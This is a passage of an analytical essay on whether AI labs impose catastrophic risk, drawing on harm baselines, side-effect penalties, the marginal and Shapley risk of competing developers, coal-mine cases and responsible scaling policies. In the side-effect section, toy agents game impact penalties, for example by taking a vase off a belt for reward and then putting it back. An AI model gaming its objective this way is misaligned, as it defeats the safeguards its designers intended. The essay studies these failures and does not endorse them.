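The best reply is that we can work out what people owe one another without considering AGI. Someone with no opinion about AI can see that the taxi driver needs the passengers' permission, that the drunk driver wrongs the pedestrian, and that the corrupt pharmacist should return the $50. If a right not to be put at grave risk without agreeing to it explains our judgments about the two drivers, we can ask whether the labs are doing something similar. The argument would be circular only if our sole evidence for the right were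 a belief that the labs are acting wrongly. The supposed right to AGI's cures also needs support from cases that don't involve AGI, and the case of the drug company that abandons its research suggests that it lacks this support.

We can't tell from the right alone whether a lab imposes a risk. We also need to know how likely a catastrophe is, whether the lab's work would help to cause it, and who has agreed to the danger. Two people could agree completely about rights and still disagree about a particular model because only one of them thinks it is safe.

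However, calling something an imposed risk on the rights baseline applies a view about rights that needs its own defence. Garnett notes a worry that a concept which depends on rights cannot be one of the foundations of a moral theory. A strict utilitarian, who thinks that only the total good matters, will not be persuaded by the reply. Other people may accept the right in everyday cases but doubt that those cases are a good guide to a technology that might save billions of lives. Häggström's taxi driver, for example, wants to save only five minutes. If one passenger were dying and could reach a hospital in time only by jumping the bridge, the driver would have a far better reason to jump, but would still have to ask the others in the car.

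## The view that no baseline is privileged

All four baselines have faults, and their defenders often rely on judgments that their opponents reject. One could conclude that no baseline is privileged. On this view, someone chose every default, even if they didn't notice, and could have chosen differently. If correct, this view would support the premise that neither building AGI nor holding back is the default. But the best-known argument for it is about property and wages.

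### Property as coercion

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the Columbia law professor Robert Hale reviewed a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to protect property, enforce contracts and mostly leave the economy alone, which he thought would leave people almost free of coercion. Hale replied that protecting property is itself coercive, because the government forces everyone but the owner to keep away from the thing owned, even if they would have used it peacefully.

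Hale's main example is a worker with no money. Although no law forbids eating in general, property law forbids this worker to eat any existing food, because all of it belongs to someone. It also forbids the worker to farm any field or run any machine without the owner's permission. The worker can usually get that permission only by paying, and can get money only by working for someone who has it. Hale concluded that the law coerces people into working for factory owners. Workers can also coerce owners by refusing to work, and Hale thought that owners pay most of what workers earn above bare subsistence to avoid this.

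If Hale is right, a market already involves coercion before anyone regulates it. Taking control of a factory from its owner and giving it to officials or a union would "merely transfer the constraining power to a different set of persons". Hale didn't mean to condemn property by calling it coercive. He complained that people demand a special justification for anything they label coercive and none for anything else, so which acts need justifying depends on which ones happen to get the label.

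Hale gives a good example against treating inaction as the natural default. A motorist tells a pedestrian, "Pay me a thousand dollars", and promises in return to take care to stop the car when they next meet on the road. If the pedestrian doesn't pay, the motorist will do nothing. Most people would still call this a threat, partly because drivers have a duty to brake, so the default here is an action, braking.

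The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about the US Supreme Court in his 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy". In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Court struck down a law that limited bakers' working hours, and over the next three decades it struck down several other laws meant to protect workers. According to Bernstein's summary in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Sunstein thought the justices' main error was to see the market under the common law, which judges had built up case by case, as part of nature. They used that market as the baseline for judging new laws. A minimum wage therefore looked like interference, while the rules of property and contract that gave employers their bargaining power did not.

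Scholars still disagree about whether this was the Court's real mistake, and Sunstein has since acknowledged that the article was not a work of legal history. Either way, an entitlement that the law created cannot be neutral just because it came first. But this only removes one objection to a law on bakers' hours, and legislators still need a good reason to pass it.

### Letting the context choose

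Norcross, who accepts only comparisons between one act and another, holds a similar view about harm. He thinks that when people say an act harmed someone but don't mention an alternative, the context of the conversation supplies one. The word "tall" works similarly. A man of average height may be tall among jockeys and short among basketball players, and there is no further question about whether he is really tall.

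When we say that Bobby Knight harmed Phil by choking him, we are comparing the choking with leaving Phil alone. The teacher of Knight's anger management course might instead compare it with dismembering him and say that Phil got off lightly. On Norcross's view, both judgments could be right.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) build this flexibility into a formal definition of harm. Roughly, an event harms a person if it causes an outcome worse for them than a default level of well-being. The default can vary with context, and they regard disagreement about it as a feature of the definition. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may have different defaults.

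They also imagine a hospital that uses software to find brain tumours. The software is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses a tumour that a human would probably have caught, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital could agree on every medical fact and still choose different baselines. The family compares the death with what a human would have achieved. The hospital replies that using the software was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy.

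This view describes the dispute well but doesn't settle it. Context can make clear which comparison is meant when the speakers have the same one in mind, but the family and the hospital are arguing for different comparisons in the same courtroom. To decide between them, a judge has to determine what the hospital owed its patients.

### The reversal test

Some people may favour the present as a default only out of status quo bias. As evidence that this bias is common, *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with very reliable service, 60% wanted to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In the second group, 58% wanted to keep their service, and fewer than 6% chose the more reliable one. It would be a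 remarkable coincidence if most people in both groups already had the service that suited them best.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad and that lowering it would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is the best one. If they can't, they may be biased. For most quantities, few of the possible values are better than those just above and below them, so it would be surprising if the present value happened to be one of those few.

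Their example is a medically safe way to make everyone more intelligent. Some people expect this to do more harm than good, perhaps because cleverer people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. The test is to ask these people whether it would be good to make everyone less intelligent. Hardly any of them think so, and those who don't are committed to saying that human intelligence is already at about the best level.

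They might answer that evolution has set it there. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer for the size of the heart relative to the body, but not for intelligence. The extra food a larger brain needs is no longer scarce in rich countries, and modern life requires much more abstract reasoning than life on the savanna did.

Another possible answer is that change is disruptive. For example, the United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. To test this answer, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. A new gene therapy would raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and it seems clear that people should take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than people were before the accident. If that would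 be bad, we should put poison back in the water, which is absurd.

A third answer is that it may be wise to leave things alone if a change might do great harm and could bring only small gains. Bostrom and Ord accept this reasoning but insist on counting unexpected benefits as well as unexpected harms.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the reversal test has limits. It gives a less definite answer for very large changes, such as the arrival of AGI. It also considers only whether a change would have good consequences, so it doesn't settle whether some acts are wrong for other reasons. For example, a patient who refuses an operation doesn't have to show that their body is already in the best possible condition. The test can therefore expose one bad reason for treating the present as the default, but there may be better reasons that it doesn't address.

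### A definition of harm with a gap in it

The first formal definition of harm to use causal models has the same gap. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns the counterfactual account into a statistical measure that a computer could use in making decisions. Its baseline is what would have happened if the agent had taken some specified default action, rather than if the agent had not acted.

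Let a be the action taken, ā the default action and U a number for how good the result is for the person affected. In simplified form, the expected harm is

h(a) = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))],

where E stands for the average over all the ways things could turn out. In words, we look at the cases in which the default would have been better for the person, and average how much better, counting all other cases as zero. The expected benefit is the same with U(a) and U(ā) swapped. The benefit minus the harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the two actions.

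Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it, and its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Survival is still equal because treatment 2 saves more of the patients who would otherwise have died, 40% of all patients compared with 30% for treatment 1. They say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

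The formula works only after someone has chosen the default action, ā. In an appendix to *Counterfactual harm*, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs. Suppose that having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob and not having them is worth 0. If Alice has no obligation to Bob, the default is that she keeps the clubs, and the harm is 0. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and the harm is 1. Bob leaves without clubs in both cases. The harm differs because Alice owes him the clubs in the second case, and the person applying the formula has to supply that obligation.

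The same thing happens in medicine. By this measure, a bystander with no duty of care does no harm by leaving a patient untreated, because the default is to do nothing. For a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, the default is to give it. If the doctor also does nothing, the expected harm is 0.3, given the survival rates above.

Duty doesn't always set the default, however. In another case, a doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues compare this with no treatment, because they take the question to be how dangerous the drug is, not whether the doctor behaved properly. They offer no general method for choosing a default, and deny that any one default suits every situation. They liken the choice to deciding whether a drug trial should test a new drug against a placebo or an older drug.

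One could try to avoid choosing a baseline by comparing each action with every alternative and reporting the largest harm. Treatment 1 would then count as harmful, because some patients who die after receiving it would have survived with treatment 2. By this standard, doctors harm patients whenever another option would have worked better, even if nobody could have known which one.

Using a default outcome instead of a default action creates another problem. Suppose Alice steals a dollar from Bob, and Eve gives him a dollar out of pity. If the default is that Bob has as much money as he started with, the theft did him no harm. Richens and colleagues think it plainly did, and they raise this objection to the definition by Beckers and colleagues.

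### Sushi, vases and open doors

Designers of AI agents face a similar choice when they try to prevent side effects, such as a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room. One method is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it changes its surroundings. The agent then receives

reward − β × d(s, s′),

where s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the size of the penalty. At the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compared three baselines in small simulated grids. These are toy worlds meant to expose faults in a definition, and they don't show how today's AI models behave.

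The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, much like the historical baseline. In one toy world, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer, and the agent only has to reach a certain square. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can return the world to its starting state. So under two of the three ways of measuring the penalty, the agent took the dish off the belt, interfering with a change it had not caused.

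The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start, much like the counterfactual baseline. This solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. In another example, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put it back on the belt.

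The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the agent left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe. But the baseline fails when an action has delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step and will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the agent receives no penalty when the vase lands.

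Designers can reduce this problem by predicting the later effects of each action and penalising them in advance. But Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a case where this isn't enough. An agent has to open the front door to go to a store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the predicted penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no incentive to close it. The snapshot of the river had the same fault, since it treated the dye factory's pollution as part of the baseline.

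The 2020 paper recommends measuring inaction from the start after all. With this baseline, the problem of the agent returning the vase to the belt recurs. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Krakovna, writing online as Vika, suggests rewarding the agent for every moment that the vase is intact, so that it no longer gains by breaking the vase. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) warns that a reward large enough to do this might also make the agent ignore other side effects once its task is complete.

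It can also be unclear what counts as inaction. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues admit that such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general. Krakovna says that a baseline should represent what happens by default rather than what should happen. We may not always be able to separate the two, since we would choose "follow the road" partly because a driver ought to do that.

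### Why some defaults are better than others

So lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists all have to supply a default that their theories don't provide. Some defaults can still be better than others. There may be no neutral way to divide an inheritance, for example, but sharing it among the children is better than giving it all to a stranger.

Zwolinski aimed his objection about refusing to donate a kidney at Hale. He adds that if a change in people's rights only moves coercion from one person to another, there is as much coercion in Sweden as in North Korea. Hale could accept this, because he wanted "coercion" to carry no moral judgment, but then calling markets coercive doesn't criticize them. Zwolinski agrees with Hale that property restricts people, but asks how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain and how directly one person controls another. A worker in a town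 with one employer may have a serious complaint, while someone who can't cut across a stranger's lawn has hardly any.

We can choose between defaults in a similar way. Suppose a landlord wants to rent out the cellar of a block of flats for storing fireworks, and a tenant upstairs objects. Allowing it endangers the tenant, and forbidding it costs the landlord money, so either rule burdens somebody. But the harm from an explosion would be permanent, whereas the landlord could still rent out the cellar next year if the plan proved safe. The tenant also never agreed to live above explosives, and would bear the danger while the landlord collected the rent. These are good reasons to treat a cellar without fireworks as the default, and they would apply equally if the landlord had already moved the fireworks in.

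Reversibility, consent and who bears the loss can each justify a default, but none settles every case. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a simple reward for being able to return to the starting state treats breaking an egg for an omelette as no better than setting the kitchen on fire, because neither can be undone. They prefer measures that depend on how many future possibilities an action destroys. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, as when someone bleeds to death while others deliberate.

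Consent can also favour action. Surgeons normally have to ask for consent before operating, but if someone arrives unconscious and bleeding, they operate without asking, because the patient would almost certainly agree. The default is then to operate, so it can't rest only on a preference for inaction.

Sometimes these considerations conflict. Suppose the landlord wants to store oxygen cylinders in the cellar for another tenant, who needs them to breathe. The cylinders would make any fire more dangerous for everyone in the building, but banning them could kill that tenant, who has no other treatment. Both choices risk an irreversible loss, and it is much less clear which should be the default. Someone who thinks AGI is the only hope for people who are dying may see it as more like the oxygen than the fireworks. That would be a serious reason to doubt that holding back is the default, but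 it depends on what AGI would do for those people, not on a general claim that no baseline is privileged.

### What would happen to the word "imposed"

A sceptic could reply that if we are going to weigh all these reasons, we don't need a default and can just compare the options and choose the best. A strict utilitarian would accept this, but the word "impose" would then apply equally to both sides of every dispute and wouldn't distinguish between them. A drunk driver would impose a risk on pedestrians, and a law against drunk driving would impose the dangers of walking home at night on the driver. A factory would impose illness on the people downstream, and they would impose unemployment on its workers by asking it to close.

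Treatments 1 and 2 save the same proportion of patients, so someone who compares only the results has no reason to prefer either. We can say that treatment 2 kills people who would otherwise have lived only if we compare it with leaving them untreated. Many people think those deaths are a good reason to choose treatment 1, and a sceptic about defaults would have to explain that preference in some other way or give it up.

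Scepticism about defaults is also hard to limit to one kind of risk. Someone who says that no baseline is neutral, and that a lab therefore can't impose a risk, would have to say the same about a drunk driver or find a relevant difference between the two cases.

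## Whether a lab imposes a risk that others would have created anyway

The historical and counterfactual accounts disagree most when several developers are creating the same danger, because each developer may add only a tiny risk to what the others would create anyway, even though all of them help to cause the danger.

A reader of the blog post that attacks marginal risk gave an example. Three developers are trying to build superintelligence, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding. Each also has a 10% chance of aligning its system, which here means making it safe enough not to kill everyone. Whoever succeeds first settles the matter, because an aligned superintelligence would stop anyone from building a dangerous one later. With n developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2ⁿ, so the chance of catastrophe is

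0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

| Developers | Chance that someone builds superintelligence | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

If one of the three developers stopped while the other two carried on, the total risk of 89.28% would fall by 2.88 percentage points. Each developer can therefore say that its marginal risk is 2.88 points. But the three shares add up to only 8.64 points, which leaves 80.64 points attributed to no developer.

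The commenter observed that going from no developers to one adds most of the risk. But all three companies are equally dangerous, so it would be odd to assign 72 points to whichever happened to start first. One can instead average each company's contribution over every order in which the three might have entered. Each comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third and last in a third, so its average contribution, which economists call the Shapley value, is (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) / 3 = 29.76 points. The three shares add up to the full 89.28.

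This is a fair way to divide responsibility among identical developers, but it doesn't show how much the risk would fall if one of them quit. A company that stopped in the hope of removing 29.76 points of risk would remove only 2.88. The larger figure might help a government decide how much each developer should pay into a disaster fund, but a developer that wants to know what stopping alone would achieve needs the smaller one.

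### When developers succeed or fail together

The calculation assumes that one developer's failure to build superintelligence makes the others no more likely to fail, but real developers use similar technology. If the three would all succeed or all fail, the chance that someone builds superintelligence is 80% and the risk of catastrophe is 72%, whether one, two or three of them try. Each developer's marginal risk is then zero, and its average share is 24 percentage points.

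Correlation between the developers' safety methods makes no difference in the commenter's example, because only the first superintelligence counts. Correlation would matter if any misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, even after an aligned one exists. With independent methods, the total risk would then be about 97.8%, and each developer would add 5.6 points to it. If the methods would all work or all fail together, the figures would return to 89.28% and 2.88 points. So a developer's marginal risk can fall by about half just because its rivals are likely to make the same mistake.

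A developer's marginal risk can also rise when everyone becomes more careful. Suppose again that any misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone and that the risks are independent. If each of three developers has a 72% chance of causing a catastrophe, each adds 0.72 × 0.28² = 5.6 percentage points to the total risk. If each has a 10% chance, the total risk falls from 97.8% to 27.1%, but each developer now adds 0.1 × 0.9² = 8.1 points. The reckless developers have smaller marginal risks because there is a 92% chance that at least one of the other two would have caused the catastrophe anyway. A low marginal risk is therefore poor evidence that a developer is careful.

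When the individual risks are small and independent, this effect nearly disappears. In the blog's example, a laboratory studies dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and its managers learn that another laboratory is just as careless. The author is right that this obviously doesn't excuse them, but the example doesn't test the excuse, because closing one laboratory would still lower the monthly risk by 0.99 percentage points, from 1.99% to 1%. A better test would be a case where the second laboratory would hire the first one's staff and take over its experiments if the first closed.

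A reply to the commenter added that if one project carries such a high risk, even its own developer should be reluctant to go ahead. The situation would then resemble a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. Three developers who believed these numbers would all rather stop than build, but each might build only because it expected the others to. "Someone else would build it anyway" could then be true for all three only because they all believed it.

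### What people do together

Someone who accepts the counterfactual account can try to recover the missing points by considering the developers' actions as a group. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested this approach in 1984. He held that two people who fire fatal shots at a victim at the same moment harm the victim together, although neither shot made a difference. Philosophers now call this plural harm.

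Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, set out a basic version of the idea before criticising it. A group of events harms a person if and only if

1. the person would have been better off if none of the events had occurred, and
2. no smaller group within it meets the first condition.

The second condition excludes irrelevant events. Without it, the group of events that harmed the victim could include a blackbird's song as well as the two shots.

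We can apply this to risk by reading "better off" as "at lower risk". In the earlier example of five equally careful labs, the risk falls only if all five stop. They are therefore the smallest group that could lower the risk by stopping, and together they impose the full 9 points.

The case of the three developers is a bigger problem for the basic version. Each developer individually makes a difference of 2.88 points, so the group of three contains smaller groups that meet the first condition. The basic version therefore implies that each developer imposes a risk but the three together do not. Carlson and colleagues find the same fault in a case where two people inject a victim with different substances, each harmless alone but deadly when mixed. Under the basic version, each injection counts as a harm because the victim would have lived without it, but the two injections together do not.

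Neil Feit, the best-known defender of plural harm, avoids this result with a broader version that also counts a group as harmful if it is made up of smaller harmful groups. Feit then refines the account to measure how much harm a group does. A group does a given amount of harm if the person would have been that much better off without it, and no smaller group within it accounts for the same amount. By this measure, the three developers together add 89.28 points, any two of them add 17.28, and each adds 2.88.

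Carlson and colleagues think Feit's account also fails because it implies that the same things can be both harmful and beneficial overall to the same person, which they consider impossible. In their example, a man with a headache takes two painkillers. Either pill alone would have cured the headache, but taking both also gives him heartburn. He would have been better off taking only one pill, whichever one he skipped, so each pill harmed him. On Feit's account, the two pills therefore harmed him as a group. But he would have been worse off with no pills, so if benefit is the reverse of harm, the same group also benefited him.

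A case like this could easily arise with AI. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 12 in 100 if only a reckless developer is building AGI, and 8 in 100 if one careful company competes with it. With two careful companies, it is 10 in 100, because they also race each other. These numbers are invented. When both careful companies compete, each adds 2 points to the risk that would exist without it, but the risk is still 2 points lower than if neither competed. Feit's account implies that the pair both harms and benefits everyone. A regulator could describe the situation without paradox by saying that the risk is lowest with one careful company, higher with two, and highest with none.

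### Belonging to a group

Even a perfect account of group harm would not settle what each member of the group is responsible for. Carlson and colleagues imagine that one person shoots a victim dead and a second then fires at the body. If the first had not fired, the second would have killed the victim. Every version of plural harm they discuss includes both shots in the harmful group, though the second hit someone who was already dead. If a rival's superintelligence killed everyone a week before a developer was due to launch its own, that developer would belong to the group in the same way.

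This is a problem for Hanna's tentative suggestion that an event is harmful in one respect if it belongs to a harmful group. By that standard, the shot at the dead body would be harmful in one respect too. Only the first shot caused the death, so the defender of plural harm still needs an account of causes to distinguish the two. Carlson and colleagues conclude that to harm people is to affect their well-being negatively, and that comparisons with what would otherwise have happened cannot fully capture this. That fits Perry's view of cases like the two fires, although Immerman notes that Carlson and colleagues have elsewhere criticised the causal version of the historical account.

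Petersson (2018) rejects plural harm in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*. He imagines a journal that turns down any paper that at least one of its two reviewers rejects, and both reject his. If they had not both rejected it, one of them still would have, so the two rejections together made no more difference to him than either one did. Defenders of plural harm get a different answer only by imagining that neither reviewer rejected the paper, which is not what would have happened if they had not both rejected it.

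Petersson is right about what would have happened, but that is not always the relevant comparison. If five labs had not all built AGI, perhaps four of them would have. But a government that can stop all five can still choose between five labs and none, and the 9 points are the relevant figure for that choice. A single lab can't stop the others, so it can't treat the 9 points as the effect of its own decision.

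Petersson therefore concludes that the shooters did not harm the victim, either individually or together. He allows that they may still have acted wrongly. He writes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to the smallest set of acts without which someone would have been better off, and that a person can share responsibility for an outcome that would have happened anyway. He rejects the principle that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to whether it occurred. He would instead require that they were causally involved, and he suggests looking at the effects that each act actually tends to produce.

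This narrows the disagreement considerably, because even someone who accepts the counterfactual account of harm can hold a lab responsible for helping to cause a catastrophe that its rivals would otherwise have caused. A lab that claims it did nothing wrong because it made no difference also has to defend the principle that Petersson rejects, which would excuse both shooters.

What others would do still matters to what a lab should do. A careful lab that actually displaces a reckless one makes people safer, like Immerman's passer-by who shoves a pedestrian out of a car's path. A lab that displaces an equally careful one can claim only that stopping would save nobody, which either of the two shooters could also claim.

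If a careful lab builds AGI on the grounds that a reckless rival otherwise would, it is better to say that the lab imposes a risk with a justification than that it imposes none. The lab then has to show that a reckless rival would take its place if it stopped, and that it has not simply sped up the rival's work.

Immerman's own account, which compares an act with doing nothing to the person affected, may not settle such cases. Risberg and Johansson (2025) argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that it fails when someone does several things at once. For example, a lab may train a dangerous model and also publish safety research that makes other companies' models less dangerous. The comparison then depends heavily on whether "doing nothing" means only not training the model or also not publishing the research.

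### Someone else would dig the coal

Judges have assessed a similar argument about fossil fuels. A mining company says that refusing it permission would not help the climate, because customers would buy just as much coal elsewhere.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered four coal leases in Wyoming. The bureau, which manages federal land, had assumed that refusing the leases would not reduce emissions because other mines would replace all the coal. The leases would supply 230 million tons a year, about a fifth of the country's coal, and the bureau gave no evidence that anyone could replace it at a similar price. If coal became more expensive, power companies would burn less of it. The government forecast that the bureau relied on also included a scenario in which coal cost 52% more and coal use in 2030 was 16%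 lower.

The court called the bureau's assumption unsupported and irrational and ordered the bureau to revise its analysis, but left the leases in place. The law required the bureau to make an informed decision, but would have allowed it to choose the more harmful option if it disclosed rational reasons for doing so. The judges objected to the bureau's estimate of what would happen without the leases, not to comparing that outcome with what would happen with them.

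A lab that says others would fully replace it needs similar evidence, because its rivals might take years to hire its staff and obtain its computer chips, or might never replace all its work. AI differs from coal in one important way, though, since a slightly smaller group of developers could still build the one superintelligence that kills everyone, whereas burning a tenth less coal causes less warming.

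In 2019 an Australian court went further. Gloucester Resources wanted to open a coal mine at Rocky Hill in New South Wales to supply steelmakers. The mine and the burning of its coal would have released greenhouse gases equivalent to at least 37.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. An expert for the company argued that without Australian coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) found that this was not certain, and thought that those countries might instead follow Australia's lead.

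The judge also found a "logical flaw" in the argument. Even if another mine might have the same effect on the environment, an unacceptable impact "remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused." This reasoning is close to the historical view, because it assesses what the mine itself would do.

The judgment supports this view less than the quotation suggests. The judge described the alternative mines as hypothetical and uncertain, so the court did not have to decide whether certain replacement would change the result. The court would also have refused the mine for its planning, visual and social effects alone. The judge rejected the claim that the world's steelmakers needed Rocky Hill because other Australian mines could meet the demand. If those mines would have sold the same amount of coal instead, refusing this mine may have prevented fewer emissions than the judge supposed.

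The Australian judgment also discusses a 2017 case from Montana, in which a US agency had counted the economic benefits of expanding a coal mine but treated the expansion's emissions as zero, because other coal would be burned if the mine didn't expand. The federal court called this illogical. If another mine would supply the coal instead, it would presumably provide many of the same jobs and taxes too. A lab makes the same mistake if it takes full credit for the medicines its AI might discover but counts only the danger it adds to what others would have created.

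The Hague Court of Appeal has considered versions of the argument twice. In 2018 the Dutch government argued that the Netherlands produced only a tiny part of the world's emissions and could not solve the problem alone. The court replied that if this were a defence, every country could excuse itself by pointing to the others. It also thought causation mattered less than usual because the claimants wanted the government to act rather than pay damages.

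In November 2024, The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned a lower court's order that the oil company Shell cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024) reports that the appeal court considered an order covering customers' emissions ineffective, since other companies could take over Shell's business of buying and reselling oil and gas. Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, similarly said that a court ruling would not reduce customers' overall demand for fuel, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026).

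The court still held that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions, based on human rights and an unwritten standard of care, as the law firm Stibbe explains in *No reduction order for Shell on appeal*. The prospect that other companies would take Shell's place counted against a particular order, but didn't remove the duty. Courts make a similar distinction when they say that someone did harm but owes little compensation. A government might likewise decide that closing one AI lab would achieve nothing, and still think that the lab was wrong to endanger people.

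The ruling also depends on what Shell would stop doing. If it stopped reselling oil that another company had pumped, the oil would still be for sale. If it stopped opening new fields, less oil might reach the market, at least until someone else opened them. The environmental group Milieudefensie, which brought the first case, began a second in April 2026 to stop Shell from drilling new fields. The first case is now before the Dutch Supreme Court. According to Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026), the court should rule in the first half of 2027. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* says one issue is how judges should assess effectiveness and causation when they impose climate duties on a single company.

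Other European courts have since disagreed about how much to demand of companies. In May 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice declined to set climate duties for BMW and Mercedes-Benz, as Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) reports. The following month, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions its customers produce, according to Euronews' *Paris court orders TotalEnergies to account for customers' emissions* (2026). The courts applied different laws to different requests, so their decisions don't count for or against the replacement excuse.

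### How people use the excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they think their own choice won't matter. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, had people choose between receiving money and saving the life of a laboratory mouse. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and if even one member of a group took the money, the experimenters killed eight mice. People were significantly more likely to take the money in groups than alone.

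A person's choice is pivotal if it changes the outcome. In a group of eight, refusing the money saves the mice only if all seven others refuse as well. If each of them had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all seven would refuse is 0.5⁷, or less than 1%. In a second experiment, Falk and colleagues asked participants how likely they thought they were to be pivotal. Those who gave lower estimates were more willing to take the money.

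The group rule can also kill many more mice even if nobody's behaviour changes. If half of all participants take the money when they decide alone, half the mice die. If half still take it in groups of eight, choosing independently, at least one person takes it in 99.6% of groups, so nearly all the mice die. Each person in such a group can truthfully say that refusing would probably have made no difference.

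In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will." They compared situations in which another participant could take a selfish action if the first declined with situations in which nobody else could. People were more likely to take the action when someone else could take it instead, but only if no social norm already condemned it.

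These experiments show that the excuse influences people, at least when the stakes are small and the rules are clear. Someone who takes the money on the grounds that refusing would almost certainly save no mice may be reasoning carefully about consequences, or may just want the money. Even if researchers could tell these motives apart, they would learn how people reason, but not whether the excuse is a good one.

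The results may still help predict what people in the AI industry will do. Society has no settled norm about building AGI, which some engineers admire and many critics consider reckless. If Bartling and Özdemir's finding carries over, an engineer with doubts about a job at a frontier lab will be more likely to take it after hearing that someone else would take it otherwise.

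## How far the labs shape the baseline they are measured against

The excuse that someone else would do it anyway also appears, in more careful language, in AI companies' safety policies, which set out the dangers a company tests its models for and the precautions it takes in response. If a company takes fewer precautions because its competitors take few, it is using their conduct as its baseline. But the competitors watch the company too, and may have learned much of what they know from it, so the baseline depends partly on its own conduct.

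### From one company's risk to the industry's

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the London research institute GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This is a standard of absolute risk, so taken literally, it applies even if a rival is selling a more dangerous model.

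Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that promise in February. Four smaller revisions followed, the latest being *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. In it, Anthropic says it faces a collective action problem, because the total risk from AI depends on many developers. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards and the others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concludes that what matters to society is "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole".

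Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. For AI that can automate AI research, for example, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats. It recommends that every frontier developer go further and make a strong argument that nobody, including its own chief executive and thieves working for a powerful state, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if others don't.

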